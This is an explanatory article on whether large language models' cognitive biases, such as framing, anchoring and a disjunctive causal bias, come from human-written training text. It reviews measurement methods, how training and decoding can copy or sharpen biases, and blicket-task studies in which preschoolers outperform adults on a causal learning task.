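# Are the cognitive biases of large language models inherited from human-written text?

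## What cognitive biases in language models are, and the claim that they are inherited

A cognitive bias is a systematic way in which people's or models' judgments or choices depart from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or expected value (the average payoff of a gamble, weighted by probability). Psychologists have documented dozens in people since the 1970s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make some of the same errors. A popular explanation is that the models learned these errors from their training material, most of which people wrote.

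A bias is a systematic departure from some standard, such as leaning the same way every time a question takes a certain form, rather than a single mistake like adding up a bill wrongly. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count only departures from answers that can be computed, such as whether an argument is valid or how probable a hypothesis is after new evidence. For other biases no such answer exists, and the standard is a rule about how a person's answers should fit with each other. In the framing effect, for example, people choose differently when two descriptions of the same facts stress different sides of them. This violates description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, a critique of policies that rest on such findings, rejects logical equivalence as a general norm of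 rational behavior. On that view, a person who responds to the wording has not necessarily made an error.

### Measuring a bias with matched prompts

A doctor can describe the same treatment outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". In the classic experiment on the effect of such wording, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some groups read the outcomes as chances of living, and others as chances of dying. In all three populations, surgery was substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chances of living. *Puzzle Surgery or Radiation*, which retells the physicians' choices from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery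 after reading of 90% survival in the first month, and 50% after reading of 10% mortality.

Experiments on people usually need separate groups, since anyone who has read one wording is likely to recognize the other. The same language model can answer both versions, because the experimenter can open a new conversation for each question and nothing carries over. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, used this method to give short clinical cases to OpenAI's GPT-4, which played 500 invented clinicians. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival statistics, and in 12% when it gave mortality statistics. The gap of 63 percentage points is nearly twice the 34 points in the physicians' data.

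Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, turn such comparisons into a bias score. They subtract a model's average answer to a neutral prompt from its average answer to a matched prompt with a bias-inducing element, then rescale the difference to run from −1 to 1. In one example, which tests for anchoring (the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate), the neutral prompt asks the model which allocation level it chooses for some purpose. The other prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%, then asks the neutral prompt's question. A positive score means the answers moved in the direction the human bias predicts, a negative score means they moved the opposite way, and a score near zero means they did not move systematically.

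Framing fits this scheme less neatly because a neutral wording is hard to find. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote one for their test in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, but gave it a secondary role because even a plain statement of the chance of success mentions success. Researchers therefore tend to measure the difference between a model's answers under two frames, which can show that wording affects the answers but not which answer is distorted.

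Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence of a bias. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran every version of their scenarios 30 times per model and shuffled the order of the options. In one scenario, 600 people are at risk, and the model chooses between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Either choice is acceptable because both options save the same number on average, but a choice that changes with the wording breaks the standard. All six models chose the safe option less often when the text described losses ("400 people will die for certain") than when it described gains, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and answered without written reasoning.

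Reasoning can reduce framing effects, though how much depends on the task. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and found that conversational models were highly sensitive to gain or loss wording, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were not. Zhang and colleagues tested one of those reasoning models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on advice about medical, financial, career and legal decisions, and its recommendation changed category (yes, no or uncertain) with the wording in about a third of cases. The figure was also about a third across their seven models, but reversals from yes to no made up only 0.63% of cases; nearly all the changes went into or out of "uncertain". The two studies may differ because a gamble with stated payoffs gives a reasoning model something to calculate, while a question about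 whether to accept a treatment mostly does not. Whatever the reason, a claim that a model has a framing bias describes its results on a particular task.

### Where human material enters training

Developers build a language model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. They assemble a corpus, an enormous body of text largely from the web, and adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

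Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses. Often they also have raters compare answers, and train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Many recent models are also trained on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, and rewarded when the result is right.

Human-made material can shape a language model at several points. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) list pretraining text, instructions and preference ratings. They add that even prompting a model to reason step by step relies on reasoning that people have written down. Web text contains whatever people happened to write. An instruction set is far smaller, and its writers were trying to give good answers. A preference rating contains no reasoning, but a rater who finds a biased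 answer convincing can pass on the bias by favoring it. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems can't pass on bias this way, and by comparing related open models, Ge and colleagues concluded that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the models that framing affects and those it does not.

### The hypothesis and its standing

The inheritance hypothesis is that models show human-like biases because developers trained them on text written by biased humans. GX-Chen and colleagues tested models on a causal learning task and found that most made the error typical of adults, while four-year-olds handled the task better. To explain this, the researchers proposed a more specific version of the hypothesis, in which models trained mostly on text by adults "naturally internalize cognitive biases characteristic of adult human reasoning". This version depends on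 the models making the same error as adults, because poor performance alone would not have pointed to adults in particular.

They did not present this as a finding. Their verb is "postulate" when they introduce the idea and "speculate" when they return to it at the end, where they widen it to take in human instructions and preferences alongside pretraining text. They then ask for future work on whether a causal link exists between human-written training text and the bias they had measured. They also warn that similar behavior in models and people does not imply the same mechanism inside. (Their review of earlier work is less guarded: it takes previous studies to indicate that models internalize human-like biases from training data.)

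Other writers make the claim more boldly. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, give three root causes of cognitive biases in models. The first is inheritance from pretraining data in which human language patterns "reflect cognitive errors". They state this as settled and cite Itzhak and colleagues. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) likewise treats the biases as human ones passed on through language. Huang and colleagues are more careful, writing that human biases pervade human text and that models "may" acquire them from it.

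The survey cites Itzhak and colleagues for a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They swapped instruction data between base models and found that a model's pattern of biases followed its base model more closely than its instruction data. This is evidence about when biases arise, but it reveals little about what in pretraining produces them, because the experiment did not vary the pretraining text on its own and the two main base models also differed in architecture. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms "remain underspecified" and list the corpus's composition and framing, filtering, sampling and the method of splitting text into tokens as possible factors.

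Resemblance to people is also limited evidence for the hypothesis. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Wang and Redelmeier also tested, showed no framing effect on the lung cancer case, and on some other cases it erred in the opposite direction from people. GPT-4 was nearly free of base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test, although clinicians struggle with this. Both models learned from huge amounts of human text, so exposure to biased writers is evidently not enough to produce every human bias. A full account would have to explain which biases models acquire.

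### Three claims under one name

"Models inherit our biases" bundles together three claims, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for all of them:

- The bias arises in pretraining.
- The bias comes from the human text used in pretraining.
- The bias comes from faulty reasoning that people expressed in that text.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. A base model could have a bias because of how the network processes its input, rather than because of the human text it was trained on. To show that the text causes the bias, researchers would have to change the text, keep the rest of the training fixed, and see whether the bias changes.

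Even that would not show that the model had absorbed bad reasoning. A corpus may well include patients and doctors who reject the treatment when told it has 10% mortality but accept it when told it has 90% survival, and a model that copied them would have inherited a bias in the full sense. But the corpus also contains textbooks and articles that describe the framing effect. A model could learn from those what people typically choose and make the same choices, even though the textbook writers reasoned well.

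Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, provide some evidence that this route is possible. They studied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which is expressed as a ratio where 1 means equal weight and 2 means losses count double. They showed GPT-4o the abstract of a research review that put the human ratio at 1.96, then offered it coin-toss gambles. Its choices implied a ratio of 1.79. The ratio was 1.04 after the abstract of a re-analysis that found almost no loss aversion in people, and 1.09 with no abstract. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, shifted in the same direction but much less. The prompt had told the models to answer only from the information provided, so part of the effect comes from following that instruction. But another experiment, without that instruction, described a made-up study in which people were either averse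 to losses or drawn to gains. Both models leaned the same way as the participants, by about the same amount whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583. These experiments only tested reports placed in a prompt, so they don't show whether reports in the training data have the same effect.

Five explanations compete with the inheritance hypothesis or limit it. Training a model to predict the next token accurately may favor certain wrong answers whatever the text is about. The architecture may also bias answers by itself. Song and colleagues argue this for causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones, and link it to biases about order. Data selection may introduce bias even if every writer reasons well, because only some of what people think gets written down, put online and kept by developers. Later training may create or enlarge a bias when human raters reward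 biased answers. Finally, the model may have learned something accurate, such as that a speaker who says "10% mortality" often means to warn, and applied it in an experiment where the choice of words carries no information.

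## Why predicting human text could copy human errors

The inheritance hypothesis depends on five premises. To explain a particular bias, all of them must hold for that bias:

1. Adults reason with the bias.
2. The text they write carries it.
3. Training a model to predict the next token rewards reproducing it.
4. The model applies the learned pattern to problems that are not in its corpus.
5. Post-training leaves the pattern in place.

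Decades of experiments support the premise about adults, at least for the best-known biases. The premise about prediction is mostly a matter of mathematics.

### What next-token training rewards

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. For each token, the loss takes the probability q that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adds up the negative logarithms:

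L = −Σ ln q(next token | the tokens before it)

A token adds 0 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution is from that of the data. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text.

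A toy case shows what this means for a biased corpus. Some effects follow a disjunctive rule, or OR rule, in which any one cause is enough. Others follow a conjunctive rule, or AND rule, in which the causes must occur together. GX-Chen and colleagues give everyday examples: either an intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm, while a heart attack might require both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility. Suppose a corpus contains many passages about ambiguous cases, and the writers settle on OR in 80% of them and on AND in 20%. If the model gives OR a probability of q, its average loss on the deciding word is:

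L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

A model with no preference (q = 0.5) has a loss of 0.69. At q = 0.8 the loss falls to about 0.50. It rises again at higher values of q, to 0.64 at q = 0.95 and 0.93 at q = 0.99, because the model gives too little probability to the AND answers that make up a fifth of the passages. The slope, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.8, so the loss is lowest there.

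This formula does not depend on whether OR was the right answer. If the evidence in those passages favored AND, the writers would have a disjunctive bias, which is a tendency to assume an OR rule even when the evidence favors an AND rule. A model that copied them would still have the lowest loss.

Real models only approximate the minimum, but base models seem to come close on some tasks. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce the loss, and pretraining should find any such correction that is easy to learn. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, counting answers with the same meaning as one answer. Base models' confidence matched their accuracy well when they answered in a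 word or a sentence. The study measured confidence against correct answers, so it doesn't show that a base model would match a biased crowd equally well.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the training objective would lead models to generate some errors even if the training text had none. An error in a model's answers therefore does not prove that the same error was in its training text.

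### How an 80% tendency becomes a 100% tendency

A language model produces probabilities, and a separate step called decoding turns them into words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares decoding to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one for each possible token. A setting called temperature rescales the pieces before the throw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while lower temperatures make the large pieces larger and the small ones smaller. Greedy decoding skips the throw and picks the largest piece.

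In the toy case, a model at temperature 1 answers OR 80% of the time, the same rate as the writers. At temperature 0.5, which squares both probabilities before rescaling them, it answers OR 94% of the time, and with greedy decoding it always answers OR. In the last two settings, the model shows a stronger bias than the writers even though it has learned the corpus perfectly.

Greedy decoding also removes errors that only a minority of writers make. If 40% of passages had wrongly settled on OR, the model would never do so. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, in an idealized setting, the loss-minimizing model is an average of the people it learned from, and that sampling from this average can't outperform the best of them. Sampling at a low temperature can, because it acts as a majority vote. They trained one model on chess games between players rated up to 1000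 and another on games between players rated up to 1300, and at a temperature near zero both played at around 1500. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which they link to less diverse data. A majority vote can correct mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a bias that most of the writers share.

Models give more concentrated answers than people, though decoding is not the only reason. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1. When the category was trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an earlier study. Across the 20 categories with human data, the top answer made up an average of 69% of model answers and 36% of people's first answers. The comparison is loose because the people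 were listing as many examples as they could. Naming an oak is also not an error, so these results are evidence about amplification rather than cognitive bias.

The answer the models gave most often was also the most frequent in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so they were not simply choosing the most common word. This is consistent with the toy case, where what matters is how often people give an answer in that context. But the high concentration of answers at temperature 1 must have another cause, and post-training appears to be part of it. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the one given most often across models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after training on instructions with good responses. Some of that increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

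*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found a similar lack of variety in how a model interpreted sentences with "only" and "even". The model reproduced the general human pattern, but it gave the maximum rating in every "only" trial, and repeated runs at temperature 1 barely differed. A hundred runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a hundred people, and a stronger average effect in a model may partly reflect this lack of variety.

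Choosing a model's most likely answer can also hide a bias. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues asked about 300 people and three models how likely one event was to cause another, such as loan defaults causing inflation. People gave higher ratings when the cause was in the middle of a chain (high interest rates lead to defaults, which lead to inflation) than when it had two separate effects, although this should make no difference. GPT-4's ratings showed no such bias at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely option, but the bias appeared as the temperature rose. The models resembled people most at temperatures between 1 and 1.9. A likely reason is that the answers were numbers up to 100, and two sets of such answers can have the same most common number but otherwise differ.

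Sharpening also does not explain every exaggerated bias. When the case in the lung cancer experiment gave survival figures, GPT-4 recommended surgery less often than the physicians did. It should have recommended surgery more often than they did if it had learned from people like them and sharpened their preference.

### Whether the text carries the bias

Most evidence of human bias comes from experiments in which people answer an unfamiliar question quickly and without help. Published text is often revised, which gives authors and editors a chance to catch errors. Forum posts are closer to laboratory answers, but even there people choose what to write about (a later section covers this selection and the filtering of web text). So an error that 80% of people make in a laboratory might appear in 60% of relevant passages, or in 30%. A model that had learned these rates and used greedy decoding,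 which always picks the most likely next token, would make the error every time in the first case and never in the second.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, call cognitive biases "omnipresent in language's statistical structure". Their examples from language statistics are how people imagine geographical maps and perceive differences between numbers. These examples show that text can record habits of thought that nobody states outright. The inheritance argument needs evidence of how often writers neglect base rates or reverse a choice when the wording changes, which these examples don't provide.

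Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, asked whether the textbooks on logic and statistics that a corpus also contains are enough to steer models away from human errors. They tested base models from Google's PaLM 2 family on syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two statements. On syllogisms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The larger models solved several syllogisms that most people get wrong, but they shared some fallacies with people. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% of human answers gave the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists.

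These results fit majority voting quite well. People's wrong answers differ on most hard syllogisms, so a vote could still favor the right answer. On the three worst human fallacies, people agree on one wrong answer, and the PaLM 2 models were also confidently wrong. The researchers did not test this explanation, and learning from logic textbooks could produce some of the same successes. Neither voting nor textbooks explains why Meta's Llama 2 models failed some syllogisms that people find easy.

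Text that criticizes a bias may not counteract it. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's loss aversion experiments, GPT-4o became more averse to losses when given the abstract of a research review that called this tendency "disproportionate". The full paper had a weaker effect, but the model still weighted losses 1.52 times as much as gains. Here too, though, the papers were in the prompt and not in the training data.

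The prompt also affects which kind of writer a model imitates. Suppose three-quarters of the passages in the toy corpus are casual posts, 95% of which conclude with OR, and a quarter are engineering reports, 35% of which do. The overall rate is still 80%. A model that can tell the two apart has a lower loss if it gives OR a probability of 95% after a casual opening and 35% after a technical one than if it gives 80% after both. With greedy decoding, it would always answer OR to casual prompts and AND to technical ones. A corpus therefore has no single level of bias for a model to inherit, and a test with one style of prompt measures only part of what the model learned.

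### Whether the pattern extends to new problems

A model could repeat a biased sentence because it has seen that sentence many times. But memorization alone wouldn't explain biased answers about the invented objects and new scenarios that experimenters often use. If the inheritance hypothesis is right, the model must also have learned something general from human text, such as that one cause is usually enough to produce an effect. Psychologists call a general belief about what kind of rule to expect an overhypothesis.

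Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how such a belief could produce errors. Suppose a model's prior (the probability it gives a hypothesis before the evidence) is 80% for OR, or odds of four to one. The model is then given evidence about a new machine that is three times as probable under AND. The odds fall to four to three, so OR still has a probability of 57%, and with greedy decoding the model answers OR every time. It would answer AND only if the evidence were more than four times as probable under AND. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formalizes a similar conflict between a frequent pairing in the corpus and the evidence in the prompt, where each favors a different answer. GX-Chen and colleagues also suggest that a skewed prior may explain the disjunctive bias they found.

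There is some evidence that models extend patterns in this way. Keshmirian and colleagues included a scenario about aliens, for which nobody has relevant experience, and found that the models' preference for causes in the middle of a chain did not depend on the scenario. They take this as a sign that the models had learned a causal principle to some degree.

Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments with two invented currencies suggest that a model can extend a pattern in human behavior to new decisions without working out the reason for it. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that a Tenit and a Tana had equal value, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This doesn't show that people liked Tenits better, because 28 Tenits were worth more than 26 Tanas. The models still favored Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when people had given up money to get them.

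The inheritance hypothesis only requires a model to reproduce people's biased behavior, so it can hold even if the model doesn't reason as people do.

### Whether post-training leaves it in place

Post-training changes a model's probabilities, so they may no longer match the corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues found that after instruction training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, models' confidence systematically stopped matching their accuracy. Written step-by-step reasoning had the same effect, even in base models. Song and colleagues argue that biased raters can strengthen a bias. Post-training also gives the model a default role as an assistant, which may make it reason like careful writers more often than like casual ones.

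Finished models do not reliably show the human pattern of bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured biases in several model families while varying how much reasoning the models could do. The average score was negative for every model at every setting, between −0.23 and −0.10, so answers mostly moved in the opposite direction from the human bias. Anchoring was the exception. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. The models may never have acquired most of these biases, or later training may have overcorrected them. Either way, most of the biases in that test ran opposite to what we would expect if models simply copied errors from human text.

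### The shared-world explanation

Even if all the steps from text to model hold, the text may not contain an error. Suppose the writers in the toy corpus were right that one cause was enough in 80% of the cases they described. Adults with long experience of switches and alarms would come to expect OR rules. A model trained on accurate reports of these devices would learn to predict OR rules too, without copying anyone's faulty reasoning. The adults and the model might then both misjudge a laboratory machine built to follow an AND rule, and young children might do better because they have less experience to mislead them.

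The same may hold for the framing effect. Dentella and colleagues note that physicians might describe a treatment positively or negatively depending on the alternatives, so the wording can be informative.

A model's behavior can't show which explanation is right. In one possible world, OR and AND rules are equally common, but writers misjudge many cases and so report OR 80% of the time. In another, 80% of the rules are OR and writers report them correctly. Both worlds could produce identical text, so training on either corpus would give the same loss and the same model, with the same answers in any experiment. Comparing the model with adults doesn't help, because adults in both worlds also expect OR. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know how common each kind of rule really is.

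Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the human preference for causes in the middle of a chain is not merely learned from acting in the world, since models trained on text have it too. The similarity suggests that text can be enough to produce the preference, but it does not show whether writers misjudge such causes or tend to describe a chain when they know of a reliable mechanism.

Cases where popular belief is known to be wrong are more informative. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) estimated GPT-4's priors, the probabilities it assigns before it is given any evidence. In one task, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, for 12 rounds. If GPT-4 combines its prior with the evidence according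 to Bayes' rule, the distribution of its answers should converge to that prior. GPT-4's priors looked much like people's for the strength of causes, coin flips and several everyday quantities, including lifespans and the running times of films.

GPT-4's predictions of how long a pharaoh would reign, however, were more accurate than those of people, who overestimate the length because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. The model was closer to the facts than to the popular error, as the shared-world explanation predicts. But this is only one case, and an easy one for a model, since people who write about pharaohs usually know more about them than participants in an experiment do. By comparison, no reference work lists how often everyday causes follow an OR rule. Zhu and Griffiths say it remains unclear how models learn such priors from human text.

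Strong enough evidence should override even an accurate prior, so such a prior can't justify every error. In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues gave models observations that left only one possible answer, and GPT-4o still did worse when the rule was AND than when it was OR. A prior could justify that gap only if it ruled out AND completely. GPT-4o may have copied human reasoning, or it may simply have failed to work through the observations.

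## How children and adults differ on a causal learning task

The disjunctive bias is useful for testing the inheritance hypothesis because adults have it and preschool children mostly don't. Preschoolers know less than adults and have weaker memory and attention, so if they solve a problem that adults get wrong, the adults' error probably isn't due to the problem's general difficulty.

The evidence comes from the blicket task, in which a learner works out which objects ("blickets") turn on a machine and by what rule. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) used the task to compare how readily 4- and 5-year-olds and undergraduates learn OR and AND rules.

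### How the task works

An experimenter places small objects on a box that can light up and play music. Participants hear that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, and that nobody can identify one by its looks. The researchers chose this wording to allow for an AND rule, in which the box might need the combined blicketness of two objects to turn on.

In the first phase, training, the experimenter places objects A, B and C on the machine alone and in pairs. In OR training, A and C each start the machine by themselves, and B has no effect. In AND training, the machine starts only when A and C are on it together. A and C are the blickets in both versions.

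Everyone then watches the same test events with new objects:

- D alone, three times: the machine stays off.
- E alone, once: the machine stays off.
- D and F together, twice: the machine turns on.

These events fit either rule, but the two rules imply different blickets:

| Object | If the rule is OR | If the rule is AND |
|---|---|---|
| D | Not a blicket, because it failed alone | A blicket, because it worked with F |
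| E | Not a blicket, because it failed alone | Unknown, because it would fail alone either way |
| F | A blicket, because D can't have started the machine | A blicket, because it worked with D |

F is a blicket under both rules, so answers about F reveal little about which rule a participant has in mind. Answers about D are more informative, because D has failed three times by itself and calling it a blicket makes sense only if the participant thinks it takes two blickets to activate the machine. Since D, E and F are new, participants can't answer by remembering which objects worked in training and have to carry over an overhypothesis about how the machine works.

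### What children and adults concluded

The first experiment tested 32 four-year-olds and about 140 undergraduates, each of whom went through the procedure twice. After AND training, children called D a blicket in 66% of their answers and adults in 24%. After OR training, the figures were 19% for children and 7% for adults.

This result left several other explanations open. Children might have kept a rough count of how often each object was on the machine when it lit up. They might say yes more readily than adults. Or adults might have understood the AND rule but reserved the word "blicket" for objects that work alone.

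The second experiment, with 74 children and 82 adults, addressed all three. The researchers first showed participants that blickets were rare, to discourage indiscriminate yes answers. They also added a test event in which D, E and F started the machine together. The machine had now lit up exactly half the times D was on it and half the times E was, so a child who only counted those times would treat D and E alike. But after AND training, 92% of the children called D a blicket and 68% called E one. Among adults, the figures were 25% and 11%.

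To check whether adults merely used the word differently, the experimenter asked participants which objects they would use to turn on the machine. After AND training, 21 of 25 children chose several objects, but 18 of 28 adults chose only one. No children chose several after OR training. D and F together would have started the machine under either rule, so adults who were unsure could have safely chosen both. Most chose a single object instead, which suggests that they were fairly confident in OR, although some may have thought the question asked for as few objects as possible.

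A baseline group of children saw the test events without any training. Of them, 42% called D a blicket, close to the 32% after OR training and far below the 92% after AND training. The children therefore changed their answers because of what they had seen in training, and did not start out expecting AND or calling every object a blicket.

A third experiment, on adults only, tested whether the bias was specific to machines or to the noun "blicket". Some flowers made a toy bear sneeze, and 27 undergraduates had to say which were "tulver flowers". After AND training, 25 said that F was a tulver flower and none said that D was, so the answers about D were even more one-sided than before. Most would have kept only F away from the bear. That choice reveals less than the choice of objects for the machine, because removing F would prevent the sneezing even if it took D and F together to cause it.

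Lucas and colleagues tested the children one at a time and the adults in groups, and the adults wrote their answers on paper. In the first experiment the adults took part during lectures, so some may have paid less attention than the children did. Inattention alone would not make them favor OR, but it could lead them to rely on what they already expected.

### Other ages and other countries

Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, tested 266 children aged 6 to 14 to cover ages between preschool and adulthood. After AND training, the share who called D a blicket was 56% at ages 6 to 7, 60% at 9 to 11, and 28% at 12 to 14. The preschool and adult figures in their comparison, 92% and 25%, came from the second experiment of Lucas and colleagues, so the study doesn't replicate the results for those two groups.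 Still, differences in testing are unlikely to explain the whole gap between preschoolers and adults, because the share fell by more than half among the children in this study.

Wente, Kimura and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status*, repeated the task in Peru and the United States. Two members of the team had also worked on the original study. In Lima, they tested 145 undergraduates and 90 children. The children attended low-cost private schools, often in poor neighborhoods. In California, they compared 96 preschoolers from Head Start, a program for families below the poverty line, with 104 from private preschools. The table gives the share of each group who called D a blicket.

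| Group | After AND training | After OR training |
|---|---|---|
| US preschoolers (Lucas and colleagues) | 92% | 32% |
| US undergraduates (Lucas and colleagues) | 25% | 11% |
| Peruvian 4- and 5-year-olds (Wente and colleagues) | 87% | 27% |
| Peruvian undergraduates (Wente and colleagues) | 10% | 11% |
| US private preschools (Wente and colleagues) | 80% | 17% |
| US Head Start preschools (Wente and colleagues) | 73% | 47% |

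AND training made every group of children more likely to choose D. The Head Start children distinguished the two kinds of training least clearly, mainly because many also chose D after OR training. After AND training, they did not choose D significantly more often than E, so a tendency to say yes could explain more of their answers than of the other children's.

The Peruvian adults gave almost the same answers whichever training they had seen. Wente and colleagues had thought that Peruvians might be more open to AND rules, because some research describes people in South American cultures as more likely to explain events by several causes acting together. They found no direct evidence of this but did not rule it out. Without training, Peruvian children called E a blicket more often than American children had, and Peruvians of both ages tended to choose more objects to start the machine, though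 the question they were asked about this was worded differently.

The evidence that adults really fail to infer AND is stronger for the American students than for the Peruvian ones. During AND training, Peruvian adults called A a blicket in only 29% of their answers and C in 20%, although the machine had started only when both were on it. For Peruvian children the figures were 79% and 72%. The evidence about A and C was unambiguous, so the adults either discounted what they saw or did not count an object as a blicket unless it worked alone. In the United States, the question about starting the machine helped to rule out the second possibility. That question didn't translate well into Spanish, where the word for "which" must be singular or plural and would have revealed whether to choose one object or several. The researchers used a vaguer question in Peru and left the answers out of their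 analysis.

### How prior beliefs could produce the difference

Lucas and colleagues explain their results with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which applies Bayes' rule at once to beliefs about which objects are blickets (the lower level) and beliefs about how blickets work in general (the upper level). Training with A, B and C changes the learner's upper-level beliefs, which then guide how the learner interprets D, E and F.

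The upper level is a family of S-shaped curves. They give the probability that the machine turns on when n blickets are on it:

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

The bias, b (a technical term unrelated to cognitive bias), sets how many blickets the machine needs. The gain, g, sets how reliable the machine is. When g is large, the machine turns on almost every time n is greater than b and almost never when n is smaller. A value of b between 0 and 1 therefore describes an OR machine, which needs at least one blicket, and a value between 1 and 2 describes an AND machine, which needs at least two.

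The researchers looked for the priors over b that best reproduced each group's answers. For adults, the best prior had a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, which means near certainty that one blicket is enough. For children, the mean was 1.2 and the variance 1.9, which makes both kinds of machine plausible. With these priors, the model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.93. But the researchers chose the priors to fit those same answers, so the correlation shows only that different priors could produce the age difference.

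A simpler example with two hypotheses shows how this works. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the experiments. Suppose an adult gives AND a prior probability of 0.05 and a child gives it 0.30, and both see evidence that is 10 times as probable under AND as under OR. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 10:

- The adult's odds go from 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 to 0.53, which is a probability of 0.34.
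- The child's odds go from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 4.3, which is a probability of 0.81.

Both learners thought OR more likely at the start, and the evidence shifted their odds toward AND by the same factor. Only the child ends up thinking AND more likely, because the child needs evidence more than 2.3 times as probable under AND as under OR, while the adult needs evidence more than 19 times as probable.

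The example assumes the learner allows for some unreliability. If the machine never failed, AND training would rule out OR, because A and C each did nothing when placed on it alone. An adult who sticks with OR must either think that a blicket sometimes fails to work or not be weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule.

It is uncertain whether children begin by favoring OR. Lucas and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers of children who had OR training and those who had none, which fits an initial preference for OR. Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas interpret the same data that way in *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (2015) and conclude that children were more willing than adults to switch. The Peruvian children showed no such preference. Without training, 60% of them called D a blicket, 73% called E one and 77% called F one, and these figures did not differ significantly.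 The Bayesian account works in either case, as long as children give AND a high enough prior for the training to make AND more probable than OR.

### How children explore by themselves

In all of these experiments, participants watched someone else test the machine, which may disadvantage adults in particular. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* that adults identified AND rules more often when they chose their own tests (82% versus 69%).

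In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged 4 and 5 run the tests on a virtual machine with three objects. Some had first seen one machine that followed an OR rule and another that followed an AND rule. The rest had seen only ambiguous demonstrations. On average, the children got the new machine to light up within 25 seconds but tested it for about three minutes in all.

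Knowing which rules were possible made this exploration more useful. Among the children who had seen both kinds of machine, 71% ran enough tests to determine which objects were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. But the children ran about twelve tests and often left out one that mattered, while a program designed to identify the blickets as fast as possible needed about four. Many of the children's extra tests checked possibilities that the program was not set up to test. About two-thirds of the children placed the same objects in different orders, and about one in six tried the machine with nothing on it.

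The children spent as much time and ran as many tests on AND machines as on OR machines. The study had no adult group, so it can't show that children explore more than adults. The children also weren't asked to name the rule.

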